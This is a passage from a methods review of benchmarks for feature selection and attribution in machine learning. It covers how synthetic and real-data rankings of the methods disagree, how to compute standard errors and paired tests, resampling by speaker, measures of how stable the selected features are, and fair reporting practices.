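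The other exception is mRMR, which came third on the synthetic data and third from last on the public datasets. Passemiers and colleagues gave it the lowest rank on two datasets where it ran for more than three days, but it also did poorly on ISOLET and MNIST, where it finished. Its penalty for redundancy may explain the difference. The synthetic inputs are independent and share almost no information, so the penalty hardly matters there. On MNIST, the penalty can make mRMR rank pixels that never change above useful ones, so many of the 392 pixels it selected may have been blank.

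Leaving mRMR out raises the ISOLET correlation from 0.5 to 0.8, which shows how strongly one of the nine methods can affect the correlation. Reporting only the higher figure would be wrong, because the reason for leaving mRMR out is that its synthetic and real-data results disagree.

### Attribution methods and disagreement between real datasets

Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, tested five attribution methods on three synthetic tasks and then ran ROAR, the removal test with retraining, on two real tabular datasets. Katakam's own method, AGOP-IxG, multiplies each input by the gradient after filtering out directions in which the gradient rarely points across the training data.

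On the synthetic tasks, AGOP-IxG ranked the inputs most accurately, followed by SHAP, Integrated Gradients, gradient times input and LIME. On Adult, a dataset for predicting whether a person's income is high, AGOP-IxG came last. The rank correlation between the average synthetic result and the ROAR result is −0.6 on Adult and −0.1 on Credit, a dataset of credit-card defaults.

Results on the two real datasets disagree with each other nearly as much as they do with the synthetic results, with a correlation of −0.5, so this may not be a failure to transfer. The gaps between methods are also tiny, with less than 2% separating the best and worst on Adult. Katakam notes that ROAR tests a ranking averaged over all examples, while the synthetic tests score each example separately.

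Because these models had learned so little, ROAR could neither confirm nor contradict the synthetic rankings. On Adult, for four of the methods, removing the top-ranked 5% to 10% of features slightly raised accuracy. On Credit, the original network's accuracy was 77.4%, but about 78% of the clients did not default, so always predicting "no default" would have done at least as well.

Synthetic tests can also give conflicting results. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues applied the same method of building ground truth to binary images, time series and tables. LIME ranked last of six methods on both images and tables, but second of five on time series, when measured by overlap with the correct scores. On the images, LIME ranked first by another measure, which rewards distinguishing relevant pixels from random ones.

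The result for tabular data also depended on the definition of importance. The researchers lowered each feature by a hundredth of its range and used the change in the model's output as the correct score. A gradient measures almost the same thing, so the plain gradient was likely to do well. It scored 0.98 out of 1, and the next best method scored 0.78.

### The case for and against synthetic tests

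Lee and colleagues argue that synthetic tests don't need to resemble real data, because they are meant to check how a method handles one particular kind of interaction between features in a controlled setting. If a method fails on a simple task with a known answer, users have little reason to trust it on tasks where nobody can check the answer.

This argument holds only if the model could realistically have learned the task. Passemiers and colleagues found that an ordinary network could memorise the labels of 1,000 examples from 64 noise inputs, and tuning the network did not solve the problem. This is a good reason to distrust neural methods on genetic data with few patients and many genes. It is much weaker evidence against them on MNIST, which has 77 training examples per pixel.

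Critics can argue that passing a synthetic test with independent inputs proves little, because dependence between features is the main difficulty of real data. *Synthetic Data for Feature Selection* (2022) supports this. On its ANDOR dataset, standard methods separated relevant features from irrelevant ones fairly well but struggled to separate them from redundant and correlated ones. In one setting, only one of the eight relevant or redundant features had a median rank in the top four, and it was a redundant one. The paper still counts it as correct, which shows how unclear the ground truth becomes when features can replace one another.

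Some synthetic tests are also too easy to distinguish most methods. In the binary classification task in *Feature Importance Ranking for Deep Learning* (2020), four of the ten inputs were relevant, and each method chose five. Every method except LASSO found all four in every run.

Designers can answer these two objections by adding correlation and noise, but their choice of formula still affects which method scores best. LIME fits a simple linear model around each example. In Katakam's tests it was a close second on the linear task but a distant last on the task with interactions, so a benchmark with only linear formulas would have made it look like a good choice.

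The evidence supports a limited use of synthetic tests. If a model has learned the task and a method still misses the relevant features, the method has a fault that is likely to recur on similar data. A method that passes has met a minimum standard but still needs testing on redundant inputs. Disagreement with a real-data ranking is not enough to dismiss a synthetic one, because methods often score almost equally on real data and real-data rankings can contradict each other.

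### What intermediate designs add

A method may do well on Syn4 and badly on MNIST for any of the reasons in the first table of this section. Intermediate designs can help identify which reason applies.

*Maximum Relevance and Minimum Redundancy Feature Selection Methods* (2019) uses three real datasets and a synthetic one with 70 features. Ten of the synthetic features are informative and independent, 20 are linear combinations of informative features, 20 are nonlinear functions of informative features, and 20 are irrelevant. A benchmark with this design can count redundant and irrelevant selections separately, whereas a single FDR would combine them.

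The fifth synthetic dataset of Passemiers and colleagues adds indirect associations, and high scores on the simpler datasets did not carry over to it. Seven features cause the label and another 74 are associated with it only indirectly, making 81 relevant features in total. TreeSHAP did best, but its top seven features included only 29% of the causes, and its top 81 included only 13% of all relevant features. Most methods had one cause in their top seven.

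Peng and colleagues came close to changing one property at a time. They tested the copula method on 11 independent inputs, then on 100 independent inputs, then on 100 correlated ones:

| FDR of the copula method | 11 independent | 100 independent | 100 correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syn4 | 2.0% | 40.3% | 41.6% |
| Syn5 | 3.8% | 9.4% | 42.0% |
| Syn6 | 6.6% | 14.6% | 43.9% |

The final error rates are almost equal but have different causes. On Syn4, nearly all the increase in error came with the extra inputs, while on Syn5 and Syn6 most of it came with the correlation. Comparing only the first and last columns would not show this difference.

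### Changing one property at a time

A benchmark could extend this approach all the way to unmodified images and speech:

| Step | The change | What counts as correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Start with Syn4, which has 11 independent inputs and noisy labels | The inputs in the formula |
| 2 | Remove the noise by giving each example its more probable label | The inputs in the formula |
| 3 | Add irrelevant inputs to reach 784 for MNIST or 617 for ISOLET | The inputs in the formula |
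| 4 | Give the inputs the correlations of the real columns | The inputs in the formula or close substitutes |
| 5 | Replace the generated inputs with real images or recordings | The inputs in the formula or close substitutes |
| 6 | Compute the label from 100 inputs with small weights | Those 100 inputs or close substitutes |
| 7 | Use the real labels in two groups, such as digits 0–4 and 5–9 | Unknown |
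| 8 | Use all ten digits or all 26 letters | Unknown |

The number of training examples should stay the same throughout, at 60,000 for MNIST or 6,238 for ISOLET. Otherwise a method might fail at step 3 simply because it has less data per input than on the real dataset.

The benchmark should also measure accuracy at every step, because accuracy is the only one of these scores available at steps 7 and 8. Measuring it requires retraining a classifier on the selected features for global methods and using a separate evaluator for instance-wise methods. Through step 6, the benchmark can report TPR and FDR alongside accuracy. If a method's TPR stays high while its accuracy falls behind the others', as happened with REAL-X, the benchmark will show this before the method is tested on real labels.

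A fall in a method's rank between steps 3 and 4 would suggest that correlation is the cause, and a fall between steps 5 and 6 would suggest that the method performs poorly with many weak features. The order of the steps can affect these conclusions, since correlation may do more harm when labels are noisy. Repeating step 4 with the noisy labels from step 1 would test for this.

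## Measuring uncertainty and reporting results

In many published comparisons on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and ISOLET, the methods differ by only a percentage point or two. A gap that small may mean that one method is better, or it may depend on which test examples, random seeds and training settings the researchers happened to use.

### Standard errors and paired tests

If a classifier gets a share p of n independent test examples right, the standard error of its accuracy is

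sqrt(p(1 − p) / n)

The standard error of an accuracy is how much it would typically vary between test sets of the same size. An accuracy of 0.956 on MNIST's 10,000 test images has a standard error of about 0.002. For an accuracy of 0.920 on ISOLET's 1,559 official test recordings, the standard error is about 0.007.

In the 2022 comparison by Yasuda and colleagues, Sequential Attention scored 0.920 on ISOLET, while Group LASSO, which penalises all of a feature's weights together, scored 0.906. On the official test set, that gap would be 22 recordings. If the two classifiers' errors were unrelated, the gap would have a standard error of 0.010, and chance alone would produce a gap this large or larger about one time in six.

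But both classifiers label the same recordings, so their errors probably overlap. A paired test such as McNemar's uses only the recordings that exactly one of them gets right:

z = (b − c) / sqrt(b + c)

where b counts the recordings only the first classifier gets right and c those only the second does. The two invented cases below have the same accuracies, 0.920 and 0.906.

| Both wrong | Only Group LASSO wrong (b) | Only Sequential Attention wrong (c) | z | Probability by chance |
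|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 47 | 25 | 2.6 | 1% |
| 25 | 122 | 100 | 1.5 | 14% |

Published averages can't show which case is closer to the truth. A benchmark should therefore release every method's prediction for each test example.

### Resampling by speaker

These calculations treat the test recordings as independent, but 30 speakers made them, with about 52 recordings each. One person's accent can cause many errors at once. If the errors on two recordings by the same speaker have a correlation r, the standard error grows by a factor of

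sqrt(1 + (m − 1)·r)

where m is the number of recordings per speaker. Even a correlation of 0.05 would raise it from 0.007 to 0.013.

A bootstrap that draws whole speakers accounts for this:

1. Draw 30 speakers at random from the 30 test speakers, with replacement. Some will appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Take all the recordings of each drawn speaker, repeated as often as that speaker appears.
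3. Compute both methods' accuracies on these recordings and subtract one from the other.
4. Repeat several thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences is the confidence interval.

A quicker check is to compute the difference in accuracy for each speaker. If those 30 differences averaged 0.014 with a standard deviation of 0.04, the average would be 1.9 standard errors from zero, just short of the 2.05 needed for significance at the 5% level.

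ISOLET's columns don't identify the speaker, so researchers have to infer who spoke from the order of the rows. A block of 52 rows that contains every letter twice is probably one person. MNIST also has many examples from the same people, since 48 employees wrote nearly half of its test images, about 104 each. Images by the same writer aren't independent, so MNIST's standard error of 0.002 is probably too low.

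### What the published error bars cover

Accuracy can vary for at least four reasons, and an error bar usually reflects only some of them. The last column refers to the error bars of Yasuda and colleagues, which are standard deviations over five runs with different random seeds.

| Source of variation | How to measure it | Covered? |
|---|---|---|
| Test sample | Resample the test examples or speakers | No |
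| Training seed | Retrain the classifier on the same features with new seeds | Yes, but combined with the selection seed |
| Data split | Divide the data again, keeping speakers apart | No |
| Selection | Repeat the selection on resampled training data | Only the part due to seeds |

Running more seeds reduces only the variation that seeds cause. Sequential Attention's standard deviation on ISOLET was 0.006, so the average of five runs has a standard error of 0.003 from seeds. Adding in quadrature the 0.007 from the finite test sample of 1,559 examples gives about 0.0074. A hundred seeds would lower this only to 0.0069.

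Changing the training settings can shift a score by much more than its reported standard deviation. When Yasuda and colleagues reran their comparison with common settings, Orthogonal Matching Pursuit fell from 0.727 to 0.580 on ISOLET, though its standard deviation was below 0.03 both times.

### Stability of the selected features

Accuracy can stay the same while the selected features change. *Utilizing stability criteria in choosing feature selection methods yields reproducible results* (2020) counts at least 16 measures of how consistent selections are. It prefers one by the researcher Sarah Nogueira, the only one to meet all five properties it considers desirable. One of these is that random selection should have a constant expected score. For M selections from d features, the measure is

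Φ = 1 − [(1/d)·Σ_j s_j²] / [(k̄/d)·(1 − k̄/d)],  with s_j² = M/(M − 1)·p_j·(1 − p_j)

where p_j is the share of selections that include feature j, and k̄ is the average number of features selected. Identical selections score 1 and random ones about 0.

Suppose a method chooses two of six features in each of three runs and returns {1, 2}, {1, 2} and {1, 3}. Feature 1 has p = 1 and adds no variance. Features 2 and 3 have p = 2/3 and p = 1/3, and each has a variance of 1/3. The average variance over all six features is 1/9. The denominator is (2/6)·(4/6) = 2/9, so Φ = 1 − (1/9)/(2/9) = 0.5.

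If every selection has exactly k features, the formula becomes

Φ = (average number of features shared by two selections − k²/d) / (k − k²/d)

Two sets of 50 MNIST pixels that share 25 have a chance-corrected overlap score of 0.47. The correction assumes that all 784 pixels are equally likely to be chosen, which makes it too lenient for MNIST. A method that chose at random from the roughly 250 pixels that vary appreciably would score about 0.15 rather than 0.

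Schäfer and colleagues computed this score for SelectArena from 25 bootstrap samples of each dataset. They describe scores below 0.40 as poor, scores from 0.40 to 0.75 as intermediate to good, and those above 0.75 as excellent. The table gives some of the methods' averages over all 71 datasets.

| Method | Stability |
|---|---|
| F-test | 0.68 |
| Laplacian score | 0.66 |
| Mutual information | 0.65 |
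| mRMR | 0.59 |
| Random forest importance | 0.54 |
| Markov blanket | 0.44 |
| Single decision tree (CART) | 0.43 |
| Lasso | 0.37 |
| Forward selection | 0.28 |
| Random selection | 0.00 |

No method had an excellent average. Random forest importance gave the best predictions, but its average was in the middle. Forward selection scored low partly because of the one-hour limit. It ran out of time in 45% of stability runs, and random features then usually filled the remaining places.

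Most methods were more stable on datasets with more examples per feature. For classification, Schäfer and colleagues calculate this ratio using only the examples in the smallest class. By that measure, MNIST has about seven training examples per feature and ISOLET has 0.4, so feature selections on ISOLET are likely to be less stable.

Stability does not show whether a method selects the right features. The Laplacian score came second on stability, but its selections predicted worse than random ones. In the three-feature example, a method that picks x1 half the time and its exact copy x3 the other half is right every time, but its stability score is only 0.25.

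On ISOLET, the bootstrap should also resample whole speakers. *CoLaDAG* (2026), a study of gut bacteria in mice, resampled whole mice instead of single samples and got a more conservative estimate of which links between variables were stable.

### When two runs pick neighbouring pixels

Exact overlap understates agreement on images. If one run picks 50 scattered pixels and another picks the pixel to the right of each, the two sets may have no pixels in common and score −0.07, slightly worse than chance, even though they would contain much the same information.

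One remedy is to count a pixel as matched if the other run selected that pixel or one touching it, then average the matched share over both directions. This also makes chance matches much more common. With two random sets of 50 MNIST pixels, about 43% would match, compared with 6% for exact overlap. The score therefore needs its own correction:

(matched share − share matched by random sets) / (1 − share matched by random sets)

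The random sets should be drawn from the pixels that vary, so that two selections don't count as agreeing just because both avoid the border. For ISOLET, where neighbouring columns may be unrelated, a benchmark could count two columns as a match if their correlation exceeds a cut-off fixed in advance. It should also report exact overlap, since looser matching can hide real differences.

### Tuning, copied scores and the choice of k

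Researchers often tune their own method more carefully than its competitors. Schäfer and colleagues tried just ten random settings of LightGBM, a decision-tree model, and raised its normalised score by 24.7% on average. A gain like that can exceed the difference between two selection methods.

Choosing settings by test accuracy adds a further bias. If ten settings are equally good and each accuracy has an independent standard error of 0.007, the highest-scoring one will look about 1.1 points better than it is, on average. Real settings tend to fail on the same examples, which makes the bias smaller, but it still favours the method with more settings tried.

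The same bias arises when researchers see test results for several values of k and report only the one where their method leads. Yasuda and colleagues avoided this on Criteo, a dataset of advertising clicks with 39 features, by publishing results for the whole range of k, which showed that the winner changed with k. A version of the LASSO was ahead of Sequential Attention with 5 and 10 features, Sequential Attention led from 15 to 25, and the two were practically tied at 30 and 35.

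Every method must also select the same number of features, k. Backward elimination starts from all features and removes them one at a time, so it can run out of time with more than k left. When this happens, SelectArena randomly removes features until k remain. Without this rule, backward elimination ranked first instead of twelfth because its unfinished selections had extra features.

Scores copied from earlier papers, like those in two of the copula paper's three synthetic tables, reflect another team's tuning, code and data. With 10,000 test examples, sampling error in a true positive rate is at most half a point, so it can't explain the 4.5-point lead that Peng and colleagues report over INVASE on Syn5. Differences in implementation could explain it, since INVASE's rate on Syn4 varied by much more than that across the four experiments compared earlier.

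Rerunning the other methods is better, but using the same settings for all of them can still be unfair, because settings that suit one method may work poorly for another. In their real-data tests, Peng and colleagues gave the competing neural methods the same architecture and settings as their own. It is fairer to give each method the same number of tuning attempts on validation data.

### Averaging ranks over three datasets

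Papers often summarise results by ranking the methods on each dataset and averaging the ranks. These averages are fragile with only three datasets, MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and ISOLET. The table ranks the six methods that Yasuda and colleagues compared by their accuracy in the main comparison and in the rerun with common settings. Lower ranks are better.

| Method | Main comparison | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
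| Sequential LASSO | 1.33 | 1.83 |
| Sequential Attention | 1.67 | 1.17 |
| Batch-wise attenuation (Liao and colleagues) | 3.67 | 4.33 |
| Group LASSO | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Concrete Autoencoder | 4.67 | 4.00 |
| Orthogonal Matching Pursuit | 5.67 | 5.67 |

Sequential LASSO leads the main comparison only because it was 0.3 points better on MNIST, and the order reverses in the rerun. The Concrete Autoencoder moves from fifth to joint third even though its published accuracies are identical in both comparisons. Ranks also don't show the size of the gaps. Batch-wise attenuation ranks above Group LASSO in the main comparison, but its average accuracy is lower because it was four points worse on ISOLET.

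Schäfer and colleagues used the Nemenyi test, which calculates how far apart two methods' average ranks must be before chance is an unlikely explanation. With 15 methods and 71 datasets, the required gap was 2.55. Random selection and the Laplacian score did worse than all the other methods. Among the remaining 13 methods, only five of the 78 pairs differed significantly.

For six methods and three datasets, the same formula requires a gap of 4.35 out of a possible 5, and no pair in the main comparison reaches it. A paper with three datasets should therefore report each result separately, with its uncertainty, and not treat the average rank as evidence that one method is generally better.

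### What a reader should find in a paper

In July 2026, Sarpong and Commey proposed a ten-item reporting checklist for studies that use attribution scores. They argue that a score is meaningful only relative to the assumptions behind it, including what replaces an absent feature and what baseline the input is compared with. They cite evidence that changing the Integrated Gradients baseline from zero to the mean can flip the sign of most features' scores for the same model and input.

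Before reporting that two attribution methods disagree, researchers should confirm that both explain the same model output at the same level of detail, with the same baseline and the same treatment of absent features. They should also check how much each method's approximation changes when it is run with more computation. A difference that remains after these checks is a substantive disagreement.

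The list below combines this principle with the statistical points above and applies it to the copula paper by Peng and colleagues.

| What to look for | In the copula paper |
|---|---|
| The definition of a correct feature | The inputs in the formula on synthetic data; only accuracy on real data |
| What replaces a hidden feature | Zero, which is black on MNIST |
| The values of k, fixed in advance | A range from 10 to 40 on real data |
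| The data split, with speakers kept apart | A random 75–25 split of ISOLET, with no mention of speakers |
| Equal tuning for every method | Copied scores in two synthetic tables; shared settings for neural methods on real data |
| Random selection as a baseline | Not among the methods compared |
| Error bars and what they cover | None in the tables |
| Stability of the selected features | Example images, but no score |

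Readers can still check some of the paper's claims against sampling error. The copula's 4.8-point gain on MNIST with ten pixels per image is about 11 standard errors, even without a paired test, so the choice of test images can't explain it.

An approximation of the copula that takes less compute scored 0.4 points lower than the full version with 10 pixels and 0.4 points higher with 30. Each gap is about one standard error, so neither version is clearly better.

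Variation between training runs is harder to judge without error bars. Without the copula, accuracy rose by 0.7 points from 10 to 20 pixels, 1.3 from 20 to 30, and 3.8 from 30 to 40. Such uneven increases may mean that single runs vary by several points, in which case part of the copula's gain could also be due to chance. Repeating both versions with several seeds would show whether it is.
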